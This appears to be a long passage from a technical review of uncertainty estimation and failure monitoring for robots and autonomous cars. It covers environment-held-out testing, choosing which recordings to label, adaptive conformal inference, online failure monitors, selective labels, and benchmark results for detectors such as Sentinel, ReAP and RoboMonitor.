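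Duchi and colleagues first used real data to test a model that estimated dopamine concentrations from the currents in an electrode. They had about 20,000 measurements from each of 15 electrodes, which all behaved slightly differently. They trained and calibrated on five electrodes, tested on the other ten, and repeated this 100 times with different choices of electrodes. Their intervals achieved the promised coverage, but to get useful ones they had to accept that about a third of new electrodes might fall short of the target. With stricter settings, the basic method returned the full possible range, from 0 to 2,000 nanomoles per litre, for every prediction, because the roughly 100,000 measurements used for training and calibration came from only five electrodes.

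In the second task, a network identified animals in pictures from wildlife cameras. Each of the 219 camera locations counted as an environment and had 874 images on average. The researchers used 50 locations for training and calibration and 169 for testing. With this many environments, the basic method gave smaller sets of possible species than an alternative that trains the model repeatedly, leaving out one environment each time. With five electrodes, the alternative had done better because it does not have to split the few environments into two groups.

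The two tasks differ in too many ways to show how much each additional environment helps. Both papers also measure coverage and interval size, not how well a warning score separates failures from successes. Sinha and colleagues report that models often perform better in new conditions after training on larger and more diverse datasets, but this finding is about the main model's accuracy, not how many environments an error predictor needs.

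### Leave-one-environment-out testing

Developers can measure this on their own data. In *leave-one-environment-out testing*, they hold out all the data from one environment, train the model and its uncertainty estimator on the rest, and test both on the held-out data. They repeat this for each environment. Each time, they must set everything that depends on data, including the warning threshold and the width of the intervals, using only the remaining environments.

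Suppose an error predictor has an AUROC of 0.93 on randomly chosen frames from six buildings. When the developers leave out one building at a time, it scores 0.90, 0.88, 0.91, 0.86, 0.89 and 0.62. These individual results are more informative than their average of 0.84, because they show that the predictor works almost as well in five of the buildings as it did on the random frames and is little better than guessing in the sixth. If the sixth is the only one with polished floors, the developers should look for more buildings with polished floors before they collect more data in the other five.

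The unit held out for testing has to match the intended use. Lawal and colleagues advise splitting data by the unit of deployment, such as an engine or a sensor. If a robot will move to new buildings, holding out one room at a time is too easy a test, because the rooms left in the training data have the same floors and lights. Holding out one day at a time is useful if the robot will stay in the same building, but it gives little evidence about other buildings.

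The same procedure can produce better training data for an error predictor if the developers apply Lahlou and colleagues' method to buildings instead of classes of images. With 20 buildings, they train 20 temporary depth networks and record each one's errors in the building it has not seen. To test the error predictor fairly, they must keep at least one more building out of the whole process. If training 20 networks takes too much computation, they can leave out four buildings at a time and train only five, but each network then gets less varied data.

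Developers can find out whether data from more environments would help by training on 2, 4, 8 and 16 buildings, with 16,000 frames in total each time, and testing on the same four other buildings. Keeping the number of frames constant separates the effect of variety from that of quantity. Repeating the test with different choices of buildings shows how much the result depends on which ones were picked. If the rate of missed failures is still falling between 8 and 16 buildings, more buildings will probably help. If it has levelled off, the failures still being missed may have causes that none of the training buildings contain, or that the camera cannot detect.

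## Keeping the estimator up to date after deployment

An error predictor that did well in every held-out building can still become outdated, because cameras age, buildings get new floors and engineers replace the perception model. Sinha and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from coping with an unfamiliar input during a single decision or a single delivery. It calls for a cycle that continues for as long as the robots operate:

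1. *Log.* The robot records its inputs, outputs and uncertainty estimates, together with the software version.
2. *Select.* A rule picks the small share of recordings that are worth labelling.
3. *Label.* A better sensor, a slower algorithm or a person supplies the correct answer, which gives the model's error.
4. *Refit.* Engineers update the error predictor, its warning threshold or the width of its intervals.
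5. *Test.* They compare the new version with the old one on recordings that neither has trained on, from both old and new conditions.
6. *Release.* They install the new version on a few robots, then on the rest, and keep the old version in case they need to return to it.

*Data Lifecycle Management in Evolving Input Distributions for Learning-based Aerospace Applications* (Banerjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes the limits on this cycle aboard a small satellite. Storage is scarce, contact with the ground is brief and intermittent, experts' labels are expensive, and the onboard computer is slow. Engineers also need time to test each version, so updates arrive in batches, some time after the inputs that prompted them. Bandwidth also limits self-driving cars, which can produce thousands of frames a minute, too many to upload over a mobile network, according to *FrameScope* (Zhu and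 Yoon, 2025).

### Choosing which recordings to label

| Rule | What it selects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty trigger | Inputs with the highest estimated uncertainty | Misses confident errors and may pick many near-duplicates |
| Novelty trigger | Inputs unlike the training data | Misses failures on familiar inputs |
| Random sample | The same share of all inputs | Finds few rare failures per label |
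| Diverse subset | Informative inputs that differ from one another | Needs more computation and a good measure of difference |

Banerjee and colleagues compared three of these rules on a network that estimates a satellite's position and orientation from simulated camera images. They trained it on 300 images with only space in the background. It then received 100 batches of 20 images. Some images had the Earth in the background or a lens flare, and the number of faulty pixels grew over time. After each batch, the rule chose images to label, and the network retrained on them before the next batch. They scored the rules on a scale where labelling no images gets 0% and labelling every image gets 100%.

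The uncertainty score in this experiment estimates how much the network's output would change if its weights varied within the range consistent with the training data. Labelling the images with the highest scores worked better on average than labelling the same number at random. The same score is also used to detect unfamiliar inputs, so the experiment does not distinguish the effect of selecting uncertain images from the effect of selecting unfamiliar ones.

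The most uncertain images may all show the same problem. To avoid selecting only those, the diverse rule describes each image by a list of numbers that shows which model weights the output depends on, and how strongly. Suppose two images with the Earth in the background both have the list (3, 0), and an image with a lens flare has (0, 2). A rule that picks the two images with the largest lists would leave out the lens flare. The diverse rule instead picks a weighted subset whose sum is close to the sum of all three lists, (6, 2). One Earth image with a weight of 2 and the lens flare image with a weight of 1 match that sum exactly.

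With this rule, the network improved about as much as it did when every image was labelled, at about half the labelling cost. Even when allowed to select 75% of the images, the rule selected no more than 60%. However, the experiment covered only one simulated task, and the labels were always correct and arrived immediately.

Uncertainty triggers can also do worse than random selection. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, selected ten-second clips to train a network that plans a car's path. The table gives the network's driving score after they added 4,000 clips to an initial 1,000. The score combines nine measures, such as avoiding collisions and keeping to the lane.

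| Selection rule | Driving score |
|---|---|
| No added clips | 72.0 |
| Highest uncertainty | 73.5 |
| Random | 80.4 |
| Diverse subset | 83.6 |
| Clips chosen by estimated benefit of each city | 84.3 |

The uncertainty trigger needed twice as many clips to match random selection. One possible reason is that it measures uncertainty by the entropy of the network's choice among possible paths, which is also high where several paths are equally reasonable. More data cannot remove that kind of uncertainty. The differences were much smaller in a collection that already consisted of difficult scenes, where the uncertainty trigger scored 87.8, random selection 88.6 and the diverse subset 89.3.

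The last rule in the table, which Dimlioglu and colleagues developed, uses small trial runs to estimate how much each city's clips improve the score and how soon the benefit levels off. It took clips from Boston and Singapore first, then mostly from Pittsburgh, and began adding clips from Las Vegas after about 2,500 of the 4,000 selections. The trial runs take extra computation, but a company could use the same approach to decide which buildings to record next.

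A trigger can also respond to events, such as an object appearing or disappearing. Zhu and Yoon found that such a trigger tends to miss gradual changes, such as a car moving from highways into a city. Their rule scores each frame by its expected value for training and by how much the scene is changing. With 10% of frames selected, the rule gave the car's object detector a lower final loss than event-based or random selection.

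All three studies measure how the main model improves, not how well an uncertainty estimator performs. An error predictor also has to learn where the model is right, so it needs some ordinary recordings that none of these triggers would prioritise.

### Confident errors and the need for random logging

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) gives the example of a classifier that identifies a white dog as a cat with high confidence. A method that collects labels only for low-confidence answers would never collect one for this dog.

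An error predictor that chooses its own training data can keep missing the same errors. Suppose it treats glass bus shelters as ordinary background. The robot then saves no images of shelters, nobody labels the depth errors there, and the next version has the same fault, however many shelters the robot passes. A different trigger for saving images may catch some of these errors, but only random logging gives every type of error a known chance of selection.

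Random logging also shows how many failures the trigger misses. For example, a hypothetical fleet records 100,000 frames, saves all 5,000 that its error predictor flags, and saves a random 1% of the rest.

| | Frames recorded | Frames labelled | Failures found | Estimated failures in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 5,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 95,000 | 950 | 6 | 600 |

Each of the six failures in the random sample stands for 100 failures, so the error predictor missed about 600 and caught about 400, or 40% of the total. Without the random sample, the engineers would know only that 8% of its warnings were correct. The 40% estimate is rough because it depends on only six failures. The predictor could plausibly have missed between about 220 and 1,310 failures, which means it caught between 23% and 65%.

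The engineers must use the same weights when they refit the error predictor. Failures make up 6.8% of the labelled frames but only about 1% of all frames, so a predictor refitted without weights would overestimate the risk almost sevenfold. The engineers should also spread the random frames over many drives, since 950 consecutive frames would cover only about half a minute.

### Adjusting interval widths after each error

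Refitting an error predictor takes many labels. *Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjusts a single number after each labelled prediction. For 90% coverage, basic conformal prediction chooses a width that 10% of the recorded errors exceed. The adaptive method replaces this fixed 10% with a share α_t, which it updates by the rule

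α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here α is the intended miss rate, err_t is 1 if the true value fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers α_t, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises α_t slightly. With α = 0.1, a miss moves α_t nine times as far as a hit does, so the increases and decreases balance when one interval in ten misses.

Suppose the robot has 1,000 recorded depth errors and drives onto wet ground. The table uses a step size of 0.05.

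| Step | α_t | Recorded error that sets the width | Interval | Actual error | Next α_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 900th smallest | ± 1.0 m | 1.4 m (miss) | 0.100 + 0.05 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 945th smallest | ± 1.3 m | 1.8 m (miss) | 0.055 + 0.05 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 990th smallest | ± 2.4 m | 1.6 m (hit) | 0.010 + 0.05 × (0.1 − 0) = 0.015 |

A third miss would have lowered α_t to −0.035. When α_t is below zero, the method returns an infinite interval, which cannot miss, so α_t then rises by 0.005 at each step. The robot would get seven infinite intervals in a row before a finite one. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 in their experiments. A larger step adapts to a shift faster but makes the interval widths fluctuate more.

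The method guarantees the long-run miss rate without any assumption about the data. Over T steps, α_t changes by γ times the difference between αT, the intended number of misses, and the actual number. But α_t can hardly leave the range from 0 to 1, because infinite intervals never miss and, at the other end, empty intervals always do. The actual miss rate therefore differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

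With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, this is 181/T. After 10,000 predictions, the miss rate must be between 8.2% and 11.8%, but after 1,000 it could still be as high as 28%.

Unlike the guarantee of weighted conformal prediction, this one also holds under conditional shift, because the method reacts to actual errors. Gibbs and Candès tested it on daily forecasts of how much stock prices would fluctuate. With a fixed α, the intervals failed for the US mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method, coverage over two-year windows stayed close to 90%. The method can update α_t only if err_t is known. A stock's true fluctuation is available the next day, but a robot without a reference sensor may never get the true value it needs to compute err_t.

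The guarantee applies only to average coverage over the stream of data, not to the next input. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the usual guarantee for this reason. If 10% of a robot's frames show puddles, the intervals can miss on every one of those frames and still have exactly the guaranteed 90% coverage, as long as they never miss on dry ground. The intervals are also likely to be narrow when the first puddle appears after a long dry stretch.

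### A failure monitor that learns after each run

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the warning threshold but does not change how the warning score ranks inputs by risk. If the score ranks failures no better than chance, moving the threshold cannot help. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, November 2026) describes a monitor that updates both the ranking and the threshold. It is used on robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

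Before deployment, a small network learns to predict from the control model's internal features whether the current run will fail. Its hidden layers then stay fixed and turn each moment of a run into a list z of 130 numbers. Only the last layer, the *readout*, keeps learning. It multiplies z by a list of weights θ to give a risk score. After each run, the system learns whether the run succeeded and chooses the θ that minimises

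Σ_k ρ^(e−k) × (average squared error of the scores in run k) + a‖θ − θ₀‖² + δ‖θ‖².

The sum covers all runs k up to the latest run e, and the correct score is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. The factor ρ reduces the influence of old runs. With the chosen value of 0.999, a run's influence halves after about 700 more runs. The second term pulls θ towards θ₀, the weights from before deployment, and the last term slightly penalizes large weights.

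A simplified case with a single weight shows the effect of this pull. Suppose θ₀ is 0.2, each new run on its own would give a weight of 0.8, and a is 10. Ignoring ρ and δ, the weight after n runs is (0.8n + 10 × 0.2)/(n + 10), which is 0.2 at the start, 0.5 after 10 runs and 0.74 after 90. The monitor therefore starts with its original ranking and changes only as new runs accumulate.

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the alarm threshold, but only after successful runs, because only they can produce false alarms. With a target false-alarm rate of 10%, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. If 40% of runs fail and the monitor correctly flags them, a rule that updated after every run would keep raising the threshold until only 10% of all runs set off an alarm. In a test of this rule, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.5%, but the monitor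 flagged only 29% of failures. Updating only after successes gave a false-alarm rate of 8.2%, and the monitor flagged 94% of failures.

#### Results in simulation

Jadhav and colleagues designed the monitor on one set of simulated tasks, fixed its settings, and then tested it once on each of five others. Every 60 runs, the conditions changed without notice, with changes such as dimmer light, recoloured objects, a moved camera and worn grippers. The table gives the AUROC for telling failed runs from successful runs of the same task, starting from the 21st run after each change. The "no pull" version is the same readout fitted first to runs from before deployment, without the pull towards θ₀. The novelty score measures distance from earlier successes and needs no new labels.

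| Test suite | Frozen | Updated | Updated, no pull | Reset when a test detects change | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 (main test) | 0.707 | 0.736 | 0.743 | 0.656 | 0.663 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0.698 | 0.748 | 0.750 | 0.672 | 0.805 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 0.781 | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.759 | 0.796 |
| Spatial, new starting conditions | 0.719 | 0.752 | 0.760 | 0.671 | 0.756 |
| Spatial, different control model | 0.663 | 0.656 | 0.650 | 0.632 | 0.629 |

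The updated monitor beat its frozen version on four of the five suites, by 0.02 to 0.05. The main test result met the criterion that Jadhav and colleagues had set in advance, but the 95% interval for the difference just reached zero. No monitor was best on every suite, and the novelty score was clearly best on LIBERO-Goal although it learned nothing from the outcomes of new runs.

Resetting the readout to θ₀ after a change lowered the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.09, even when the reset came at the exact moment of the change. Most of what the monitor had learned in one condition seems to have remained useful in the next.

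Before conditions first changed, the updated monitor ranked failures less accurately than the frozen one on four of the five suites, by up to 0.038. The frozen monitor was already fitted to those conditions, so updating on a few more outcomes mainly added noise.

False alarms stayed between 8% and 9% of successful runs overall, but rose to between 19% and 37% when lighting and objects changed together. The monitor needs about 1 MB of memory and 2 milliseconds per decision on one core of a small robot computer, so a robot could easily run a frozen copy beside it.

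#### Results on recorded robot runs

The real-robot evidence comes from 434 recorded runs of four control models on small robot arms. The monitors processed replays of these recordings and never ran on a live robot. Each sequence began with 15 runs of one task, used to fit and calibrate the monitors, and later switched without notice to another task or another version of the control model. The table gives the average AUROC after the switch.

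| Monitor | AUROC after the switch |
|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.536 |
| Reset when a test detects change | 0.543 |
| Full reset, told when the switch happens | 0.613 |
| Retrained on all past runs every 20 runs | 0.625 |
| Updated after each run | 0.656 |

The updated monitor beat the frozen one for all four control models, though not immediately. Both had an AUROC of 0.53 in the first ten runs after a switch, but in runs 21 to 30 the updated monitor reached 0.71 while the frozen one was at 0.51. An operator usually knows when a robot's task changes, so the full reset is the fairer comparison, and the updated monitor beat it by only 0.044. Before the switch, the updated monitor again did worse than the frozen one, at 0.56 compared with 0.62.

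These runs can't be used to estimate the false alarm rate on real robots, because five calibration runs are too few to set a 10% threshold. The only changes tested were new tasks and new versions of the control model, so gradual ageing of a camera or gripper remains untested outside simulation.

### An earlier robot fleet

*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Sirius-Fleet, a system that updates its monitors between rounds of deployment rather than after each run. A fixed network predicts several possible futures from recent camera images. A failure classifier and a novelty detector score these futures, and the robot calls a person if either score is too high. After each round, engineers refit the classifier on the latest data and add to the novelty detector's record of familiar situations. The novelty threshold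 also loosens on tasks where people intervene less often.

Over three rounds, the robots and their human helpers together completed more than 95% of tasks, both in simulation and on real arms. The control model's success without help rose by 13% in simulation and 45% on the real arms. In a comparison on five simulated tasks, monitors with fixed thresholds led to too many interventions or lower success. These results are for the whole system, including the retrained control model and the people, so they do not show how much of the benefit came from updating the monitors.

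Sirius-Fleet labels the stretch before each human intervention as a failure, so the classifier learns what worried only five operators. After the first round, people watch only when the monitor alerts them. If it misses a failure, nobody intervenes, and the recording enters the next training set as ordinary operation. Having a person watch a few randomly chosen runs in full would reveal such failures, but it would take up some of the labour the monitor was meant to save.

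### Outcomes that an alarm hides

If an alarm stops the robot, nobody learns whether the robot would have failed. Statisticians call this *selective labels*. A bank has the same problem because it learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them.

A model trained only on the observed cases can go badly wrong. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs an example in which the observed data contain only one type of case, always with the same outcome. Training pushes the model's parameter to the highest value allowed, which can be arbitrarily far from the right one. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model can only extrapolate for a group whose outcomes never appear in the data. A robot that stops at every glass door, for example, will never collect the evidence that most glass doors are harmless.

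One remedy is to let the robot continue after a random share of its alarms. If it continues after half of them, each resulting outcome counts twice in training to represent the outcomes that were not observed. Jadhav and colleagues simulated this with their recorded runs. Compared with training on every outcome, the AUROC changed by −0.019 to +0.002 with double weights and by −0.004 to +0.006 without them, so the missing outcomes did little harm. However, the robot would still have to continue after half of its alarms, which is acceptable if the worst result is a dropped cup but not if the robot might hit someone.

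When it is too dangerous to continue and observe the outcome, experts can judge what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses such judgements for patients whose treatment decisions made it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered. It evaluates these cases separately from those with known outcomes, because the experts may be wrong. Robot engineers can also replay the situation in a simulator, but this takes modelling effort, and the result is only as reliable as the simulation of the failure.

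The problem is smaller for perception errors than for task failures. A depth camera can measure the stereo software's error whether or not the robot proceeds. But it can't measure the error in a corridor the robot now avoids altogether, so the planner should occasionally send the robot there under supervision.

### Wrong labels and rare failures

Automatic labels, which come from a better sensor or from consistency over time, tend to be wrong in the same bad conditions as the model. Zhu and Yoon's car gets its labels from a detector with about 13 times as many parameters as the car's own detector. The larger detector makes fewer mistakes, but it receives the same images, so glare can cause both to fail.

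Jadhav and colleagues measured how much bad labels harm their monitor. The figures are changes in AUROC compared with perfect and immediate labels.

| Fault in the outcomes | Simulated suites | Recorded robot runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% reversed | −0.020 to −0.005 | −0.014 |
| 20% reversed | −0.038 to −0.006 | −0.036 |
| 50% missing | −0.022 to +0.003 | −0.060 |
| All five runs late | −0.008 to +0.006 | −0.021 |

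In simulation, wrong outcomes did more harm than missing ones, so discarding doubtful labels can be better than keeping them. But on the recorded robot runs, where outcomes were scarce, losing half of them did the most harm. These faults were random, whereas real label errors cluster in particular conditions, such as low sun on wet ground, and could lead the monitor to treat those conditions as safe.

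Engineers can reduce clustered errors by adding a reference with different weaknesses, such as a laser scanner beside an infrared camera, though this requires more hardware on a few robots. People can also check a random sample of automatic labels from each condition. If 20% of the sampled labels in strong sunlight are wrong, engineers can discard all the labels from that condition, but they must then treat strong sunlight as a condition without data.

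Severe failures cause a different problem because they are rare. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that guaranteeing how well a failure detector works would require calibration data from failed runs as well as successful ones. If each robot averages one severe failure per 10,000 hours, a fleet of 100 robots working eight hours a day has one every 12.5 days. To set a threshold that catches the next failure with a probability of 90%, engineers need at least nine earlier ones, by the same ranking argument as for environments. Collecting nine would take the fleet almost four months and a single robot about 31 years, and conditions must not change during that time.

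Engineers can pool data across fleets, stage failures on a test site or in a simulator, and train on smaller errors that often precede severe ones. Each option relies on the substitute data resembling real failures. Engineers can also train the error predictor on equal numbers of failures and successes, as Liu and colleagues do. This helps it learn from few failures but inflates the predicted probabilities of failure, so engineers then have to recalibrate them using the true failure rate.

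### Forgetting and retrained models

A network that trains only on recent data may lose what it learned earlier. After a winter of updates, an error predictor may no longer recognise summer glare. Zhu and Yoon counter this with *replay*, which mixes old recordings into each training set. In their system, 30% of the training frames come from earlier phases, and the more recent of those phases contribute more frames. In the fourth phase, for example, the 180 replayed frames include 39 from the first phase, 58 from the second and 83 from the third.

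Replay requires storage and longer training, and old recordings can be wrong for present conditions. If a technician has replaced the stereo cameras, last year's errors came from hardware no longer in use. Engineers should keep old images of summer light but drop error labels that depend on the old cameras. A fixed test set from earlier seasons and buildings will show whether an update has made the error predictor worse there. Jadhav and colleagues' readout avoids most of this problem because it keeps running sums over all past runs and forgets very slowly. Removing the forgetting changed its AUROC by at most 0.004.

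Retraining the perception model makes old error labels outdated even if nothing in the environment has changed. Suppose a new depth network handles puddles well but mistakes glass for open space. An error predictor fitted to the old network will still flag puddles and will miss the new errors on glass. If the predictor uses the network's internal features instead of the image, its inputs will have changed too.

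When a perception model is updated, engineers can run the new model on stored recordings, compare its outputs with the stored reference measurements, and refit the error predictor before release. The recordings need to include raw images, not just the old model's outputs, and some drives that the new model was not trained on. Engineers should test and release the new model and the refitted predictor together. Stored recordings cannot provide task outcomes for a new control model, because it would have moved the robot differently. Those outcomes have to come from new runs, and the recorded robot tests suggest that an updated monitor may need about 20 runs before it is better than a frozen one.

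### Privacy and the cost of keeping raw data

Many of these remedies require more logging, and a robot that saves images in homes, offices or streets also records faces, screens and number plates. Random logging is especially hard to justify to the people in the pictures, because most random frames show no fault.

Selecting frames on the vehicle reduces how much data it uploads. Zhu and Yoon do this to save bandwidth, and at their main setting the car sends about 10% of its frames for labelling. Those frames still show whatever was in view, including any faces. Blurring faces before upload protects privacy better, but an error predictor for pedestrian detection may then learn from blurred faces, which it will never encounter on the road.

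A monitor can also learn on the robot and store no recordings. Jadhav and colleagues' readout works this way, since it uses only its running sums and the outcome of each run. But without recordings, engineers cannot inspect a past failure, correct a wrong label or recompute errors for a new perception model. Deleting recordings after a month causes a similar but less severe problem, because no summer images would be left to replay in winter. A company could keep a small permanent set from places where everyone has agreed to the recording, but such places may not include the conditions in which its robots fail.

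## Evidence from driving and robot perception

A warning can prevent harm only if it leaves time to act. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), its driver takes 2 seconds to react, and braking slows it by 7 metres per second each second. The car covers 60 metres before the driver brakes and another 30²/(2 × 7) = 64 metres before it stops. If fog limits the view to 60 metres, a warning about a stationary car comes too late even if the software detects the car as soon as it is visible, so a useful system has to warn about the fog before any obstacle appears.

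AUROC does not measure this timing or how often warnings are false at the chosen threshold. Its meaning also depends on what was new in the test and what the researchers counted as a failure.

### Road-anomaly benchmarks

A segmentation network labels every pixel of a street image as road, car, pedestrian or one of a few other classes. It has no label for a mattress, so it gives a mattress on the road one of these labels, possibly "road". Road-anomaly benchmarks test whether a score for each pixel reveals such objects.

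Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) built part of *Fishyscapes* by pasting cut-out objects, such as animals, into ordinary street images. This provides exact labels with little effort, but a detector may react to the edges of the cut-out rather than to the unfamiliar object. Another part of the benchmark therefore uses real photographs of small objects on the road. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) uses only real photographs, with one set showing unfamiliar objects anywhere in the scene and another showing obstacles on the road ahead.

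Both benchmarks report average precision, which is precision averaged over all levels of recall, and FPR95. FPR95 here is the share of ordinary pixels that a detector flags when its threshold catches 95% of the anomalous ones, which differs from the definition used for whole images.

Pixel-level scores can hide missed objects. Suppose an image of 2 million pixels shows a lorry tyre that covers 20,000 pixels and a brick that covers 200. A detector that finds the whole tyre but misses the brick catches 99% of the anomalous pixels but only one of the two objects. Even an FPR95 of 1% means that the detector flags about 20,000 ordinary pixels, as many as the tyre covers. Chan and colleagues therefore also score whole objects by comparing each connected group of flagged pixels with the true objects.

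The BRAVO challenge (Vu, Valle and colleagues, *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, 2024) tests failure detection and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection together. Its images include bad weather, artificial lens flare and added objects. One part of the score measures how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy on known classes, and the other measures how well it detects unknown objects. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, so a good result on one part cannot make up for a poor result on the other.

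All three benchmarks score single images, and their scores don't depend on the car's speed or stopping distance.

*Defensive Perception* (2023) uses Monte Carlo dropout to measure a segmentation network's uncertainty across the whole scene. It then uses that uncertainty to estimate the network's current accuracy, for example as a drive continues into night, rain or snow. The car could slow down when the estimated accuracy falls below a limit. The estimate is reliable only if uncertainty rises as accuracy falls, but dropout can give low uncertainty on inputs far from the training data.

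### Four monitors for learned robot policies

A learned policy is a network that chooses a robot's movements. Unlike with still images, researchers can let a robot continue until it completes its task or fails, then compare a monitor's warnings with the outcome. Four recent monitors base their warnings on different signals.

Lee and Har estimate a policy's epistemic uncertainty without training several copies of it. They make four altered versions by adding small random changes to some of the weight matrices:

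W′ = W + (σ/√d) A Bᵀ.

A and B are random matrices with only 64 columns each, so the changes take little memory. W has d inputs, and σ sets the size of the change. All five versions receive the same camera images, instruction and random starting noise, and the variance between their proposed movements is the warning score. The robot carries out the original policy's movements. *Action sampling*, the closest alternative, keeps the weights fixed and varies only the starting noise. It mainly measures aleatoric uncertainty, such as the choice between several equally good ways to grasp a cup.

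*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes Sentinel, a monitor with two parts. The first part compares the robot's consecutive plans, which overlap because the robot plans several movements ahead, carries out the first few and then plans again. It samples many plans each time, measures how much their distribution has changed for the overlapping movements, and adds up these changes over the run. A large total indicates erratic behaviour. The second part detects failures in which the robot moves consistently but, for example, puts an object in the wrong place. It uses a general vision-language model, such as GPT-4o, to judge from a video of the run so far whether the robot is making progress.

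*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trained two networks on recorded successes and failures. One estimates the risk of failure from the current image. The other predicts the features of a future image, assuming the robot carries out its proposed movements, and estimates the risk from those features. ReAP raises an alarm if either risk exceeds its threshold. The target risk rises evenly from 0 at the start of a failed run to 1 at the end, so nobody has to mark when the failure began. This label is rough, since the early part of a failed run may look normal.

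The fourth monitor, *RoboMonitor*, also learns from labelled failures, after training on unlabelled robot recordings. With 52 labelled runs, it identified the current phase of the task correctly 93% of the time, but its average precision for failures was only 46%. Failures are rarer than ordinary phases, so a small set of labelled runs contains few examples of them. With 100 labelled runs, average precision for failures rose to 72%.

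### Changed objects, positions and tasks

Lee and Har ran 6,000 simulated trials on 12 sets of table-top tasks, each with one kind of change that the policy had not trained on. A trial counted as a failure if the robot did not complete the task. The table gives the AUROC for each kind of change, averaged over four sets of tasks. The last column is for another action-sampling score, which measures how widely the sampled hand positions spread out.

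| What changed | Altered weights | Action sampling | Spread of hand positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions of objects | 0.836 | 0.774 | 0.765 |
| Surroundings | 0.843 | 0.786 | 0.874 |
| Colour, texture or size of objects | 0.919 | 0.883 | 0.889 |
| All changes | 0.866 | 0.814 | 0.843 |

Altering the weights did better than action sampling on all 12 sets, but the spread of hand positions worked better when the surroundings changed. The averages don't show how poor the results were on one of the four sets with moved objects, where the AUROC was 0.640 for altered weights and 0.484 for action sampling, slightly worse than guessing. The policy succeeded in only 21% of these trials, so the monitor did worst on a set where the robot usually needed help. This may be because all five versions repeated the same memorised movement and therefore agreed on a wrong action, as ensemble members can.

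Lee and Har trained the policy to put a green cup in a box with a real robot arm and tested it with a black cup. The policy succeeded 30 times and failed 20 times. Altering the policy's weights to estimate uncertainty gave an AUROC of 0.862 for distinguishing failures from successes, compared with 0.803 for sampling actions, but a detector of unfamiliar features reached 0.948. The same type of detector averaged only 0.736 in the simulated trials. Lee and Har suggest that unfamiliarity may be more closely related to failure when the robot has only one task.

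The size of the weight changes also matters. On 30 runs with the green cup, the AUROC was 0.750 with σ = 0.10 but 0.400 with σ = 0.30. The best σ for the same type of policy in simulation was 0.6. The method needs no training, but choosing σ this way required recorded failures, including ten for the real robot.

In a harder test of transfer, ReAP's developers trained it on seven simulated tasks and tested it on three entirely new ones. They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without a false alarm. Guessing gives 0.5. ReAP scored 0.677 on the new tasks, compared with 0.770 when it had trained on all ten tasks. Even the 0.677 depended on data from the new tasks, because the developers set the thresholds using successful runs of those tasks. A detector of unfamiliar features scored 0.661, and its difference from ReAP's 0.677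 is small compared with the variation between training runs.

A new control policy can also reduce accuracy even if the tasks stay the same. On runs of a policy called π₀, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.865 when it had trained on runs of that policy and 0.818 when it had trained on runs of another, OpenVLA. On OpenVLA runs, it was 0.770 after training on OpenVLA and 0.676 after training on π₀. ReAP does not use a policy's internal features, so its inputs keep the same form when engineers replace the policy, but the types of failure can still change.

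Sentinel's tests show why a monitor should not treat every change as a failure. When two simulated robots had to close a box, new box sizes reduced their success rate from 91% to 41%. Sentinel caught all the failures with the new boxes and raised false alarms on 10% of the successes. A detector that compared the policy's internal features with those from earlier successful runs also caught all the failures, but it raised false alarms on every success.

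RoboMonitor's live tests used two tasks, and it had trained on labelled runs of both, so its results show how well it works in familiar settings.

### Failures caught and false alarms

| Monitor and task | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, pushing a chair (real robot) | 10 of 10 | 1 in 10 successful runs |
| RoboMonitor, packing reels (real robot) | 15 of 18 | None in 40 runs |
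| RoboMonitor, sorting tools (simulation) | 11 of 12 | None in 40 runs |
| ReAP with OpenVLA, ten household tasks (simulation) | 62 of 75 | 21 in 75 successful runs |
| ReAP with π₀, the same tasks (simulation) | 51 of 60 | 3 in 90 successful runs |

In this table, a failure is a failed run, except for RoboMonitor, where it is a single event, such as a missed grasp, that the robot may still be able to correct. RoboMonitor's false alarms are unnecessary recovery attempts.

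The tests on real robots are small. Sentinel caught 10 out of 10 failures, but its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 74%. RoboMonitor raised no false alarms in 40 runs, but its true false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 7%.

Combining two warnings in ReAP caught more failures but also raised more false alarms. With OpenVLA, the network that predicts future risk caught 58 failures and raised 13 false alarms. Adding the network that judges the current image increased these totals to 62 and 21. Each network's threshold was meant to give false alarms on about 15% of successful runs. The actual rates were 17% and 19%, and at least one network gave a false alarm on 28% of successful runs.

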